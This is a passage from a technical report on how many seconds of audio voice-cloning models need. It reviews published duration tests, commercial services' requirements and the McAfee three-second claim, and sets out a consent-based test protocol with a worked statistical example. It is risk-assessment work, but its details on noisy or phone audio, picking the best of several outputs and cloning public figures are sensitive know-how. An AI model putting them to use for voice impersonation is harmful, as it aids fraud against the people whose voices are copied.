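Later developers continued to cite three seconds. *VALL-E 2* (2024) presents the successor to VALL-E, describes the new model's speech as equal to human recordings, and repeats that VALL-E needs "only a 3-second recording". The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), from the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, also advertises "3-second voice cloning", although the team trained its model on more than 5 million hours of speech in ten languages, over 80 times as much as VALL-E had.

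Two other studies from 2024 compared clip lengths, and both found that longer clips help. *Disentangling the Prosody and Semantic Information with Pre-trained Model for In-Context Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested voice conversion. Similarity rose with clip length for both the paper's system and YourTTS, but the paper's system already scored high at 3 seconds.

The other study, *The ISCSLP 2024 Conversational Voice Clone (CoVoC) Challenge* (Xia, Guo and colleagues, 2024), describes a contest in which 11 teams cloned 20 Mandarin speakers. Six of the clips were up to 5 seconds long, eight were between 5 and 10 seconds, and six were between 10 and 25. Similarity tended to rise with clip length, especially between the shortest group and the middle one. Because the systems had very different designs, this trend is more general than a result for one model. However, each length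 group contained different people, so a few voices that are easy to clone could have produced part of the trend. Xia and colleagues also measured similarity against the clip itself, which favours longer clips for the same reason as in the VALL-E test.

### Duration curves from 2026

Four models published in 2026 come with tests of several clip lengths. The results cannot be compared across rows because each test used its own speakers and measure.

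| Model | How the model uses the clip | Measure | Results by length of clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVoiceCloning | Averages it into one embedding | Listeners' similarity rating, 1 to 5 | 3.87 at 2 s, 3.94 at 4 s, 4.02 at 6 s, 4.03 at 8 s |
| A text-to-audio-video model | Places it before the new speech and adds a speaker embedding | Similarity score | Rises from about 1 s, level from 4 s |
| Alania-2 | Takes the voice from the clip, without a transcript | Similarity score | 0.56 at 5 s, 0.64 to 0.67 at 20 to 30 s, speech breaks down at 60 s |
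| RSE-TTS | Compresses it into eight vectors and adds a speaker embedding | Similarity score | 0.378 at 3 s, 0.448 at 6 s, 0.518 at 12 s, 0.569 at 24 s |

In *MambaVoiceCloning*, lengthening the clip from 2 to 8 seconds raised the similarity rating by only 0.16, and each rating has a margin of error of about 0.1. Six-second clips of VCTK speakers were rated 4.02 in the duration test and 4.09 in another test in the same paper. That difference of 0.07 is nearly half the gain from the longer clips. The model probably works about as well with 4 to 6 seconds of speech as it ever will, and only a little worse with 2.

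*Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* describes a model that generates a video together with its soundtrack. In 82 trials with different settings, the developers found that similarity rose as clips lengthened to 4 seconds; beyond that, the gains were negligible. They do not give the scores at each length. Below 2 seconds, one of their three similarity measures dropped sharply. They suspect that the speaker encoder, taken ready-made from Qwen3-TTS, fails on such short clips before the rest of the model does.

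Saygili and colleagues tested Alania-2, the commercial Turkish system, on clips of 5 to 120 seconds. They made clones of four speakers, each reading three texts three times. Speech recognition software got 47 percent of the characters wrong with 60-second clips and 90 percent wrong with 120-second clips, so by then the model was no longer reading the text. Recordings this long make this model's output worse unless the service trims them first.

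The cleanest 20 seconds of a recording scored 0.672, compared with 0.637 for the first 20 seconds. Saygili and colleagues caution against reading much into differences below about 0.05, so this result only suggests that the choice of excerpt also matters. The same caution applies to the small differences between 20 and 30 seconds. With only four speakers, the curve is a good guide to the model's general behaviour but not to how it will perform on any particular voice.

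Ma and colleagues' test of RSE-TTS on 30 speakers gives the clearest evidence that a model's clones can keep improving with more audio. They took excerpts of about 3, 6, 12 and 24 seconds from the start of the same recording and had the model read the same four sentences each time. They compared the results with a separate recording of the speaker, which avoids the problem in the VALL-E test. Of the 30 clones, 28 were better at 12 seconds than at 3, and all 30 were better at 24 seconds than at 3.

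The scores for the shorter clips are probably too high, however. Besides the eight vectors, RSE-TTS uses a conventional speaker embedding of 192 numbers. To isolate the effect of the eight vectors, Ma and colleagues always computed this embedding from the 24-second clip, so the model in the "3-second" condition also had information from the other 21 seconds. Someone with only three seconds of speech would have to compute both the vectors and the embedding from those three seconds, and would probably get a score below 0.378. The benefit of going from 3 to 24 seconds is therefore probably larger than the published 0.191.

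The retrieval system of El Hajal and colleagues needs more audio than any of these, and its results level off at around a minute. That reflects its unusual design, so it is weak evidence about the state of the field.

### Why some models stop gaining at 4 seconds and others at 24 do not

Averaging explains many of the early plateaus. Suppose that a clone's error has a fixed part b, due to details that the embedding cannot hold, and a random part that shrinks with the square root of the clip's length T, as the error of an average usually does:

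error(T) = b + s / √T

Here s is the size of the random part at one second. Going from 1 to 4 seconds of speech removes half of s, and going from 4 to 16 seconds removes only another quarter. After that, nearly all of the remaining error is b, which more audio cannot reduce. *MambaVoiceCloning* averages its clip in this way, as the system of Jia and colleagues did, and both show most of their gains within a few seconds.

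By contrast, RSE-TTS's score rose by 0.070, 0.070 and 0.051 with successive doublings of the clip. If averaging were the only source of improvement, and the score fell in proportion to the error, each gain would be about 71 percent of the one before, giving 0.070, 0.050 and 0.035. The actual gains shrank more slowly, which suggests that longer clips gave the model new information about the voice as well as a steadier estimate of what it already had.

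The design of the encoder makes this plausible. RSE-TTS reads the clip together with its transcript, and each of its eight vectors can use information from any part of the recording. One vector could reflect how the speaker pronounces a certain vowel, which a three-second clip may not contain. The transcript matters, because when Ma and colleagues gave the encoder the same words in reverse order, the average score fell from 0.538 to 0.497. Building the encoder from a model that already generates speech also helped. On one English benchmark, such an encoder scored 0.530, while an otherwise identical one that started from random numbers scored 0.400. The quality of the encoder therefore matters as well as the size of the summary.

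The size of the summary cannot explain every early plateau, because the text-to-audio-video model has access to the entire clip while it generates speech and still stops improving at 4 seconds. A likely reason is that its developers used speech clips of 1.2 to 2.5 seconds during training, so the model had little opportunity to learn to use longer ones. Chen and colleagues similarly trained their model to rebuild hidden speech from a visible stretch of 2 to 3 seconds, and it performed well at 3 seconds. Ma and colleagues, by contrast, kept complete reference recordings in their controlled experiments.

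If this explanation is right, a developer could move the plateau by training on longer clips, without changing the model's design. None of these studies tested that directly by training one model twice with different clip lengths, so the explanation remains a reasonable guess. It could also explain why Alania-2 fails on long clips. The real recordings in its training data had been cut into segments with a median length of about 10 seconds, and a 60-second clip is much longer than that.

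How much audio a model needs can also depend on how it uses the clip. Alania-2 works with 20 to 30 seconds when it takes only the voice from the recording, but when it continues the recording as a prompt, 20 seconds is already too long for usable results. Qwen3-TTS can also use a clip in both ways, and Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, found a problem with short clips. A model that continues a recording also needs its transcript, and an error matters more when the transcript is short. When they replaced one word of the transcript with a wrong one, Qwen3-TTS appeared to repeat, skip or invent words in 65 percent of cases with three-word transcripts, and in fewer than 20 percent with transcripts of more than eight words.

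At an ordinary speaking rate, eight words take about three seconds. A one-second clip may therefore carry a recognisable timbre but still be impractical for the route that needs a transcript, unless that transcript is perfect. The route that uses only a speaker embedding avoids this problem because it needs no transcript, but it copied the timbre less closely on clean audiobook recordings. A tester who reports a single audio requirement for Qwen3-TTS would have to state which route it applies to.

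Where the plateau falls can also depend on the measure. A similarity score may keep rising after listeners stop noticing improvements, or it may level off while they still hear the rhythm of the speech improve. *MambaVoiceCloning* based its curve on listeners' judgments, while Ma and colleagues used a score, which may explain some of the gap between 6 seconds and 24.

### Better clones from the same few seconds

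Across the curves, the amount of audio at which similarity levels off fell early and has shown little consistent change since. Jia and colleagues' 2018 model levelled off at about 5 seconds, and two of the 2026 models level off at 4 seconds and at 6 to 8 seconds. The similarity reached at that point has risen much more clearly.

Listeners rated the clones that Jia and colleagues made from 5 seconds of audio 1.39 points below real recordings of the same VCTK speakers. VALL-E's clones of speakers from the same collection, made from 3 seconds, scored 0.48 points below real recordings. *MambaVoiceCloning* reports a gap of 0.28 points for clones of audiobook readers made from 6 seconds. The three tests had different listeners and instructions, and the last also had different speakers, so the exact sizes of these gaps mean little. But the fall from 1.39 to 0.48 is too large to be explained by differences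 in the wording of the questions.

Comparisons are more reliable when all the models go through the same test. The developers of the text-to-audio-video model compared theirs with XTTS-v2, an open model from 2024, and with Qwen3-TTS, on 674 clips from 30 speakers. They used three embedding models to measure how similar each clone was to the average of four real clips of the speaker. With ECAPA-TDNN, XTTS-v2 scored 0.611, the larger version of Qwen3-TTS scored 0.709 and their own model scored 0.770. With a WavLM-based model, the scores were 0.940, 0.951 and 0.951, in the same order. The improvement over two years therefore looks much smaller with the WavLM-based model than with ECAPA-TDNN.

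Listeners could usually tell cloned speech from real speech. Baroudi and colleagues played three listeners pairs of clips, one real recording from a meeting and one clone saying the same words, and asked which was real. A perfect clone would be chosen 50 percent of the time. Listeners chose the clone in 6 percent of rounds for XTTS-v2, and in 9 percent for Chatterbox and 1 percent for F5-TTS, two other open models. Qwen3-TTS reached 27.0 percent when it continued the clip it was given and 35.6 percent when it used only a speaker embedding.

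The transcripts of the meeting clips averaged 84 words, which would take about half a minute to say, so these figures do not measure three-second cloning. The test was also demanding, because listeners could compare the clone directly with a real recording that contained background sounds from the meeting, and all three listeners mentioned such sounds as a clue. The comparison between models is still fair because every model received the same clips.

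*Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, published in July 2026, reports a similarity score of 76.1 percent on a set of noisy clips, up from 65.6 percent for Qwen3-TTS, released that January. Some models have matched real recordings on this kind of measure. In the English test reported in *MiniMax-Speech*, real recordings scored 0.730. The model scored 0.692 when it used the clip only through its speaker encoder, and 0.738 when it also received the same clip as a prompt with a transcript, so the higher score required no additional audio.

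Someone with more audio can get past the plateau by fine-tuning. In Saygili and colleagues' test of four speakers, clones made instantly from the best 20 seconds of each person's speech scored 0.659, and clones fine-tuned on one to five minutes scored 0.772. Lengthening an instant clone's clip from 5 seconds to 20 or 30 produces a gain of about the same size. *MiniMax-Speech* describes a lighter form of fine-tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only the numbers that represent the speaker.

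A better model needs less audio to reach a given score, even if its scores level off at the same amount of audio as an older model's. In the VALL-E test, YourTTS needed 10 seconds to reach a score of 0.394, which VALL-E passed somewhere between 3 and 5 seconds. For the 11 speakers new to both models, VALL-E scored higher with 3 seconds of audio (0.389) than YourTTS did with 10 (0.344). If success had meant a score of 0.34, the audio required for these speakers would have fallen from between 5 and 10 seconds with YourTTS to 3 seconds or less with VALL-E. A developer who tracks only the point where scores level off would miss this change.

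### What commercial services ask for

Companies that sell voice cloning usually state how much audio a customer should supply. OpenAI previewed Voice Engine in March 2024 without a general release, and said it worked from a single 15-second sample. ElevenLabs specifies 10 seconds for Eleven v4, and Google specifies 30 seconds for Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS. Several companies also sell what they call professional clones, which they fine-tune on much longer recordings.

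| Service | Year | Audio the company specifies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Voice Engine | 2024 | 15 seconds |
| ElevenLabs, professional clone | 2025 | At least 30 minutes |
| ElevenLabs, Eleven v4 | 2026 | 10 seconds |
| Google, Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS | 2026 | 30 seconds |
| Alania-2, instant clone | 2026 | 3 to 30 seconds, with 20 to 30 recommended |
| Alania-2, professional clone | 2026 | 1 to 5 minutes |

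These lengths are product decisions, not measured thresholds. If they were thresholds, the table would suggest that Google's 2026 model needs twice as much speech as OpenAI's 2024 model, which is hard to square with the progress in published tests. A company may ask for a longer clip to get consistent results from poor microphones, to reduce complaints from customers whose first attempt sounds wrong, or to have enough speech to check that the speaker has agreed. Another company with the same model could accept much less.

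The minimum clip length that a service accepts may not be backed by published test results. Alania-2 accepts clips as short as 3 seconds, but the duration test that Saygili and colleagues published started at 5 seconds. The test does support the upper limit of 30 seconds, because the model was stable up to that length and broke down at 60 seconds.

Professional clones also require more audio than instant ones partly for commercial reasons. Alania-2's professional clones need as little as one minute of speech, while ElevenLabs asks for at least 30. Professional narrators who license their voices can easily record for half an hour, and they care about small flaws that would not matter to someone making a short video. The 30-minute requirement therefore does not show that a convincing clone needs that much speech.

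### The claim of an 85 percent match from three seconds

News articles and fraud warnings often state that three seconds of audio are enough to clone a voice with an 85 percent match. The figure comes from a May 2023 report on voice-cloning scams by the antivirus software maker McAfee. Its researchers tested cloning tools available online, and one produced what they described as an 85 percent match from three seconds of speech. They reported a 95 percent match with more recordings and further training.

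McAfee said the percentages came from its researchers' own benchmarking. It did not explain what counted as a match, how many voices the researchers had cloned or how two real recordings of one person would have scored, so it is unclear what the percentages mean. If 85% meant a similarity score of 0.85, its significance depends on the embedding model. In Tang and Groh's test, 0.85 would have been below the average for x-vector, an older model, and about twice the average for ECAPA-TDNN.

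McAfee reported no test of how many people the clone would fool or how often it would succeed in calls, so the 85 percent figure should not be read as either rate. The same report included a survey of about 7,000 adults in seven countries, which asked whether they had come across voice-cloning scams and whether they thought they could recognise a cloned voice. The survey did not measure how well they could tell a three-second clone from a real person.

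The weaker claim that three seconds can be enough for a close imitation has better support. In the VALL-E paper, which Wang and colleagues had published four months earlier, listeners rated clones of 40 audiobook readers, each made from three seconds of speech, almost as similar to the speaker as real recordings were. The paper reports the model, the speakers, the question put to listeners and the score for real speech. The result also has limits that are not apparent from the McAfee figure: the speakers were reading aloud, the listeners did not know them, and the clones of a group with more varied accents scored lower.

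## Measuring the audio requirement of a new model

A developer can measure a model's audio threshold by cloning the voices of consenting speakers from clips of several lengths and finding the shortest length at which the clones meet a set criterion. The result depends on who the speakers are, how clean their recordings are and which outputs the tester counts.

### The test, step by step

The tester should write down the criterion before generating any speech, because someone who has already seen the results can pick a criterion that gives a convenient threshold. One reasonable choice is a normalised same-speaker rate of 0.8 among listeners who do not know the speakers.

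The tester also has to decide how to run the model. The *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers an open speech model, describes supplying the reference audio both as a sample of the voice and as a passage for the model to continue. Leaving out the passage made the clone slightly less similar to the original voice. It is best to find the settings that clone most closely on a few practice speakers, then keep them unchanged for the main test, which should use different people.

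About 100 speakers is a good target for the main test. Each speaker's written consent should cover the cloning as well as the recording, who will hear the results, and when the results will be deleted. Speakers should vary in accent, age and language, with at least a few dozen in each group being compared. Existing collections are often too small for this. Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open models in *RVCBench* on speakers with 12 accents from the VCTK collection, but the Australian, British, New Zealand and Welsh groups had one speaker each. They therefore treat those results as descriptions of individual voices and do not rank the accents.

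Each speaker records at least a minute of continuous speech as reference audio, and some different sentences on another day to compare with the clones. They also record a further five minutes of speech so that the tester can fine-tune the model later.

The tester cuts each speaker's reference audio into nested clips of, for example, 1, 3, 5, 10, 30 and 60 seconds, where each clip is the beginning of the next longer one. Every speaker then appears at every length, so a group of easily cloned voices cannot make one length look better than another, as could have happened in Xia and colleagues' contest. The tester also cuts a second set of clips from a different part of the recording, in case the opening phrase of the first set is unusual.

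The clips should come from continuous speech, cut at natural pauses where possible. *When Fine-Tuning Fails and when it Generalises* (2026) describes a test that made longer clips by joining short recordings and shorter clips by slicing long ones. Quality rose with clip length for some speakers and fell for others, which the paper attributes to unnatural breaks in the audio. Cutting at a pause changes the length slightly, so the tester should record each clip's actual length. Small differences can affect the results. In *Zero-Shot TTS With Enhanced Audio Prompts* (2026), shortening the clips by an average of two seconds lowered the similarity scores of both models tested.

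Only distinct seconds of speech should count towards a clip's length. A ten-second video with four seconds of talking counts as a four-second clip. Repeats should not count either, although repeating a clip can improve the clone. *VoiceStar* reports that giving its model the same recording several times raised the similarity score from about 0.63 to 0.66.

Six lengths are enough for a first test. If the threshold seems to fall between 5 and 30 seconds, more lengths in that range are worth testing. Jin and colleagues found that similarity rose fastest up to about 8 to 12 seconds, after which only the stronger models gained much. In *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS* (2026), a test with nested clips from 30 seconds to 30 minutes, the clones' pace, emphasis and intonation improved with clips of up to about 10 minutes, while the similarity score barely changed. A test that ends at 60 seconds would miss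 such gains, which might matter to listeners who know the speaker well.

The model then generates the same sentences from each clip, none of which appear in the speaker's recordings. The tester should keep this set of clips and sentences for later versions of the model. The company HeyGen similarly used the same 245 combinations of recording and script for every system it compared in *HeyGen Voice* (2026).

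Listeners hear each clone alongside a real recording of the same person that was not used as reference audio, and say whether both voices belong to one speaker. In the same session, they also judge pairs of real recordings, some from one person and some from two similar-sounding people. The tester does not tell them which pairs are which, and needs both kinds of real pair to calculate the normalised rate.

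Listeners should be familiar with the speakers' accents, because someone who doesn't know an accent may accept a clone that reproduces it inaccurately. *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity* (2026) cites an experiment in which people distinguished real recordings of their own voices from clones with 87 percent accuracy, mainly by accent and prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech). The same paper criticises an existing set of accent ratings because most of the raters were American and nobody had established whether they knew the accents.

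Attention checks should suit the question listeners are asked. HeyGen included pairs containing a clean recording and a degraded copy of it. Listeners chose the clean one 94 percent of the time when asked about clarity, but only 83 percent when asked about similarity to the reference. Some who chose the degraded copy may have been listening carefully, since it is still the same voice. In a test of identity, a safer check is to pair a man's voice with a woman's.

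With 100 speakers, six lengths and four judgements of each speaker at each length, the test needs 2,400 judgements of clones. The two kinds of real pair need 400 judgements each, which brings the total to 3,200. If each listener judges 40 pairs, the tester needs 80 listeners.

### Noise, compression and phone lines

Published tests often use speech that people read aloud in a quiet room. Someone cloning a stranger's voice is more likely to find a voicemail greeting or a video with music playing. Noise masks some details of a voice, so five seconds of this audio usually contain less information about the voice than five seconds of clean speech. A threshold measured only on clean recordings will therefore tend to understate how much public audio the model needs.

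Even moderate noise can have a large effect. When background noise was 12 decibels below the speech (about one-sixteenth of its power), Alania-2 skipped 29 to 49 percent of the words in the text. In another test, with clean clips, it skipped 0.18 percent. Saygili and colleagues do not say how many clips they used for the noisy test, so the range is only a rough guide. A longer clip might not help, because the model was failing to read the text.

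Other models handle noise better. Jin and colleagues mixed ten kinds of noise, including a cafeteria and a car, into the reference audio. About half of the 18 models they tested made hardly any more word errors than with clean clips. A second voice in the background caused more trouble, and every model's clones became less like the target speaker as that voice got louder.

A tester can measure these effects by making degraded copies of the clean clips:

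| Condition | Change to the reference audio | Everyday equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Add street or café sounds at 20, 12 and 5 decibels below the speech | A video filmed outdoors |
| Compression | Save the clip at a low bit rate, then convert it back | A clip that people have shared several times |
| Music | Add a song at 12 decibels below the speech | A social media video |
| Phone bandwidth | Keep only frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz | A voicemail message |

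Testing every condition at every length would be expensive, but clips of 3, 10 and 30 seconds are usually enough to show how far a condition moves the curve. The pairs of real recordings should be degraded in the same way, because noise also makes real voices harder to recognise.

Degrading clean clips artificially lets a tester compare each clip with its original, but it may miss some features of real recordings. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* has 894 test cases that use real noisy, echoing and telephone-like recordings. These recordings have no clean versions, so testers can use them to rank models but not to measure how much noise worsens a given model's output. To provide both versions of the same speech, some of the consenting speakers could record themselves on a phone in the street while also wearing a good microphone.

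Compression and phone lines can also affect the clone itself. Jin and colleagues applied MP3, AAC and Opus compression and a telephone filter to finished clones, and the telephone filter distorted the sound most. They did not apply them to the reference audio, so their results do not show how much more speech a model needs when the reference is a phone recording. If the criterion involves a listener on the telephone, the tester should filter the clones as well as the clips.

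Removing noise from a recording does not always help. MiniMax and ElevenLabs offer noise removal as an option for cloning, and *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* tested both services on noisy, echoing and telephone-like clips. The option made the speech sound cleaner in all six comparisons but lowered the similarity score in five. A flaw in the measurement may explain part of the drop, since the score presumably compares a cleaner clone with a noisy original. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models*, cleaning helped with noisy amateur recordings but could slightly reduce similarity for studio recordings. A test on noisy audio should include both untreated and cleaned clips, because testing only one could overestimate how much audio the model needs.

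### Cloning into another language

A cloned voice usually resembles the speaker less when the new speech is in a different language from the reference audio. For the text-to-audio-video model, the mismatch lowered the average similarity score by about 0.05. Its developers measured this in the same 82 trials they used to study clip length, but do not name the languages or give a margin of error.

Some models have much more difficulty. Alania-2 scored only 0.41 when it produced Turkish speech from English recordings, while a larger model that Saygili and colleagues trained on their Turkish data scored 0.64. They tested Alania-2 before the last stage of its training, so the released version may do better.

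A similarity score also doesn't fully measure how convincing a clone is in a new language. *Accent Analogy Guidance* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes how the accent of the reference audio carries over into the new language. The usual ways of adjusting a model to make the accent more native also made the voice less like the speaker's. A Korean speaker's English clone might therefore sound like the speaker with a Korean accent, or like a native English speaker with a somewhat different voice. Which is more convincing depends on how well the person actually speaks English. The best comparison is with bilingual speakers, using real recordings in both languages as the control pairs.

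### Differences between groups of speakers

A single threshold for all speakers can hide large differences between groups. *It's not a representation of me*, the 2025 study of ElevenLabs and Speechify, looked for bias against speakers with African, American, Australian, British and Indian accents. In one part, 250 people compared real recordings with clones of speakers who shared their accent. On average, they rated the accuracy of the clones' accents at 78.5 percent for ElevenLabs and 69 percent for Speechify, and the ratings were fairly even across the five accents.

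The differences were clearest in the services' ready-made voices, which imitate no particular person. Listeners agreed with ElevenLabs' accent label 100 percent of the time for American voices, but 12 percent of the time for Indian voices and 10 percent for African ones. Several of the 26 people interviewed about clones of their own voices also said that Speechify had given them the wrong accent.

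These results do not show whether some groups need longer clips, because the researchers did not vary the clip length. Each interviewee supplied a one-minute recording, which may be long enough to hide a difference that would appear at three seconds. If a model's training data included few Nigerian speakers, for example, their curve might be far from the American speakers' curve for short clips and closer to it for long ones.

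A gap between groups of speakers can also reverse from one model to another. In *No-Shot Text-to-Speech*, Francis, Netzorg and colleagues (2026) compared clones of gender-expansive speakers, meaning people who do not identify as cisgender, with clones of speakers who were mostly cisgender. They gave each of six models about ten seconds of speech per person, and 16 listeners rated the clones' similarity to the original voices from 0 to 100. The gender-expansive speakers' clones got lower ratings with two models (43 against 55 for XTTS, and 40 against 59 for LinaSpeech) but higher ratings with three others (for example, 75 against 68 for F5-TTS).

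The listening test used only four speakers from each group, so a few unusual voices could have produced these differences. Similarity scores for one of the models, Zonos, varied with the embedding model used to compute them. One gave higher scores to the gender-expansive speakers, another gave higher scores to the comparison group, and a third showed no significant difference. Someone testing a new model therefore can't assume a gap exists or predict which group will do better, and has to measure it with listeners and enough speakers.

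If the thresholds differ between groups, the tester should report each with its margin of error. The group with the lowest threshold is the easiest to impersonate from a short recording, while the group with the highest benefits least from legitimate uses, such as restoring a lost voice from a few old recordings.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester clones 100 speakers at six clip lengths and collects four judgements of each speaker at each length. For real recordings, listeners answer "same" for 90 percent of pairs from one person and 10 percent of pairs from two similar-sounding people. The results for the clones are as follows:

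| Clip length | "Same" answers out of 400 | Share | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 136 | 34% | 34% |
| 3 seconds | 196 | 49% | 51% |
| 5 seconds | 236 | 59% | 59% |
| 10 seconds | 280 | 70% | 69% |
| 30 seconds | 328 | 82% | 82% |
| 60 seconds | 348 | 87% | 88% |

For a normalised rate of 0.8, the required share of "same" answers is:

0.10 + 0.8 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.74

The share passes 74 percent somewhere between 10 and 30 seconds. To find the point more precisely, the tester fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that suits percentages because it always stays between 0 and 100. The share p depends on the clip length T in seconds:

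p(T) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × log₂ T))

Because of the logarithm, doubling the clip length has the same effect whether it goes from 5 to 10 seconds or from 30 to 60. Standard statistical software finds the values of a and b that best fit the answers, here a = −0.683 and b = 0.445. Each doubling multiplies the odds of a "same" answer by e^0.445, or about 1.56.

Setting p to 0.74 and solving for T gives the threshold:

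log₂ T = (ln(0.74 / 0.26) − a) / b = (1.046 + 0.683) / 0.445 ≈ 3.89

T ≈ 2^3.89 ≈ 15 seconds

To find the margin of error, the tester can use a bootstrap. The computer draws 100 speakers from the original 100, allowing repeats, keeps all the judgements of each speaker it draws, and fits a new curve to get a threshold. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95 percent of the thresholds form the confidence interval. Jin and colleagues also resampled whole speakers 1,000 times to calculate the margins of error for their benchmark scores.

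The computer has to draw speakers and not individual judgements, because judgements of one speaker tend to agree. Some voices are easy to clone, and 40 listeners who hear the same good clone provide much less information about the model than 40 listeners who each hear a different person's clone. If m is the number of judgements per speaker and ρ is the correlation between two judgements of the same speaker, then N judgements are worth about this many independent ones:

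N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose ρ is 0.2. With 100 speakers and four judgements of each, the 400 judgements are equivalent to 400 / 1.6 = 250 independent ones, compared with only 400 / 8.8, or about 45, for 10 speakers and 40 judgements of each.

The effect on the threshold is even larger, because a speaker who is easy to clone from one second of audio is usually easy to clone from 60 seconds too, so the errors at different lengths don't cancel out. If the same correlation of 0.2 applies between lengths, a standard approximation gives these intervals around the estimate of 15 seconds:

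| How the tester collected 400 judgements at each length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| All judgements independent | 12 to 18 seconds |
| 100 speakers, 4 judgements of each | 10 to 21 seconds |
| 10 speakers, 40 judgements of each | 4 to 50 seconds |

The test with 10 speakers could not distinguish a model that needs a short voicemail greeting from one that needs most of a minute of speech. Recruiting more listeners would hardly help, because the uncertainty comes from the small number of voices. These intervals also treat the 90 and 10 percent rates for real recordings as exact. A full bootstrap would recalculate both rates in each round, which normally widens the intervals.

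The same curve can express the effect of noise in seconds of audio. Suppose background noise reduces the share of "same" answers at 10 seconds from 69 to 59 percent. Suppose also that it changes the odds of a "same" answer by the same factor at every other length and leaves the rates for real recordings unchanged. This is equivalent to halving the length of every clip, so the threshold would double to about 30 seconds. The same ten-point gap between two accent groups would mean that one group needed twice as much audio as the other.

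The simple logistic curve assumes that the share keeps rising towards 100 percent. If the share actually levels off at 70 percent, the curve may still cross 74 percent beyond 60 seconds, although the model would never reach that level. The tester should compare the curve with the data at the longest lengths and, if the results flatten out, fit a version with a lower ceiling. If the clones never reach the required share, the tester should report "not reached at 60 seconds". For a model that breaks down on long clips, as Alania-2 does, the tester should report an upper limit as well as a threshold.

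### How the test can go wrong

A model's training data may include hours of speech from the test speakers, in which case a one-second clip may only need to identify a voice the model has already learned. *ClonEval* (2025), an open benchmark for voice cloning, lists this as a limitation because some of the models it tests may have trained on its test recordings. The speaker encoders used to score the clones can also have trained on the test speakers' voices. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026), a study of Japanese voice actors, notes that two cloning systems had undisclosed training data and that two of the speaker encoders had trained on YouTube or television audio that may include the actors.

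Some evidence suggests that models treat speakers in their training data differently from other speakers. *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (2026) describes attempts to make a model unable to clone certain people while it could still clone everyone else. For 15 people outside the training data, the researchers could separate blocked voices from permitted ones with a score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For 15 people in the training data, the best score was only 0.77. The experiment measured how hard voices were to remove, so it doesn't show how much less audio is needed to clone a voice from the training data.

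Testing on new recordings of people with little speech online largely avoids the problem of using voices that are already in the training data. But it may overestimate how much audio is needed to clone public figures, whose voices probably are in that data. A tester could also recruit consenting podcasters or lecturers and report the threshold for that group separately.

Using the same embedding model for training and scoring also makes a speech model look better than it is. A speech model trained to score highly on one embedding model can learn to raise its score without sounding more like the person. The developers of the text-to-audio-video model reduced this risk by scoring their clones with three embedding models, none of which was the encoder that supplied the voice to their model.

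Using several embedding models to score similarity is better than using one, because they often disagree. *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025) compares three cloning systems using four embedding models. Two of the embedding models consistently placed one system's clones further from the real speaker than the other two systems' clones, but the overall results were not fully consistent. In *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, the model LongCat-AudioDiT scored higher than CosyVoice3 on a Chinese test with WavLM (0.818 to 0.781) but lower with ERes2Net (0.806 to 0.837).

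Picking the most accurate speaker verification model would not help, as Ahn and colleagues' results suggested. In *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained embedding models in 35 ways and compared their scores with people's ratings of how alike two speakers sounded. The correlation between a model's equal error rate and how well its scores matched the ratings was only 0.07. Changing the training method for one model raised its agreement with listeners from 0.11 to 0.41, while its equal error rate stayed at 1.47 percent. If the criterion is about people, the threshold should therefore be based on listeners' judgments.

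Developers often hand-pick the outputs they play in demonstrations. If a developer generates 20 clones and plays the best three, listeners hear the model's best results but can't tell how often it succeeds. In the main test, the tester should use the first output for every speaker and sentence, and count failures such as missing words.

Some services choose between outputs automatically. Alania-2's service checks most segments of speech for faults such as long pauses, regenerates any that fail up to twice and keeps the best attempt. A test through the service therefore measures this selection as well as the model. Selection can make a large difference. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is:

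1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83 percent

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the user can recognise the successful one. But attempts from the same poor clip will often fail in the same way, so the gain is probably smaller. Real users can also choose between outputs, so the best of five is a useful second result if the tester reports it separately from the first output.

Finally, the tester needs a fine-tuned comparison to see how close to the speaker the model can get. Suppose that clones from 60-second clips reach a normalised rate of 0.6. If fine-tuning on five minutes of speech raises the rate to 0.95, the model can reproduce these voices but cannot get enough information about them from a single 60-second clip. If the fine-tuned clones also reach only 0.6, the model may be unable to reproduce the voices, or the test may be faulty, for example because the comparison recordings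 were poorly chosen. Saygili and colleagues hold back 10 percent of each speaker's recordings when they fine-tune, and compare the fine-tuned and instant clones with that unused speech.

### Reporting checklist

A report on a model's audio threshold should include:

- the version of the model, its settings and the way it received the reference audio
- the criterion, the exact question put to listeners and the date on which the tester fixed them
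- the number of speakers, with their accents, ages and languages, and what they consented to
- any reason to think that the speakers' voices were in the training data of the model or the scoring software
- the clip lengths in seconds of distinct speech, and how the tester cut the clips
- the noise, compression, music, phone and language conditions
- the number of outputs per clip and the rule for choosing between them, including any automatic retries
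- the number of listeners, their familiarity with the accents and the number of judgements per speaker
- the share of "same" answers at each length, and for both kinds of real pair
- the fitted curve and the threshold, with a confidence interval from resampling speakers
- separate thresholds for each group and recording condition, including any that the model did not reach
- the embedding models behind any similarity scores, and whether the developer also used them in training
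- the result after fine-tuning, with the amount of speech used

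## Estimating what a new release adds to the risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing tools allow. Reducing the audio needed to clone a voice adds to that risk only if it exposes more people to cloning or makes existing kinds of fraud easier. To estimate marginal risk, a developer needs to know how much of people's recorded speech is public, what criminals can already do, and how the new model differs from the tools they have.

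### From seconds of audio to numbers of people

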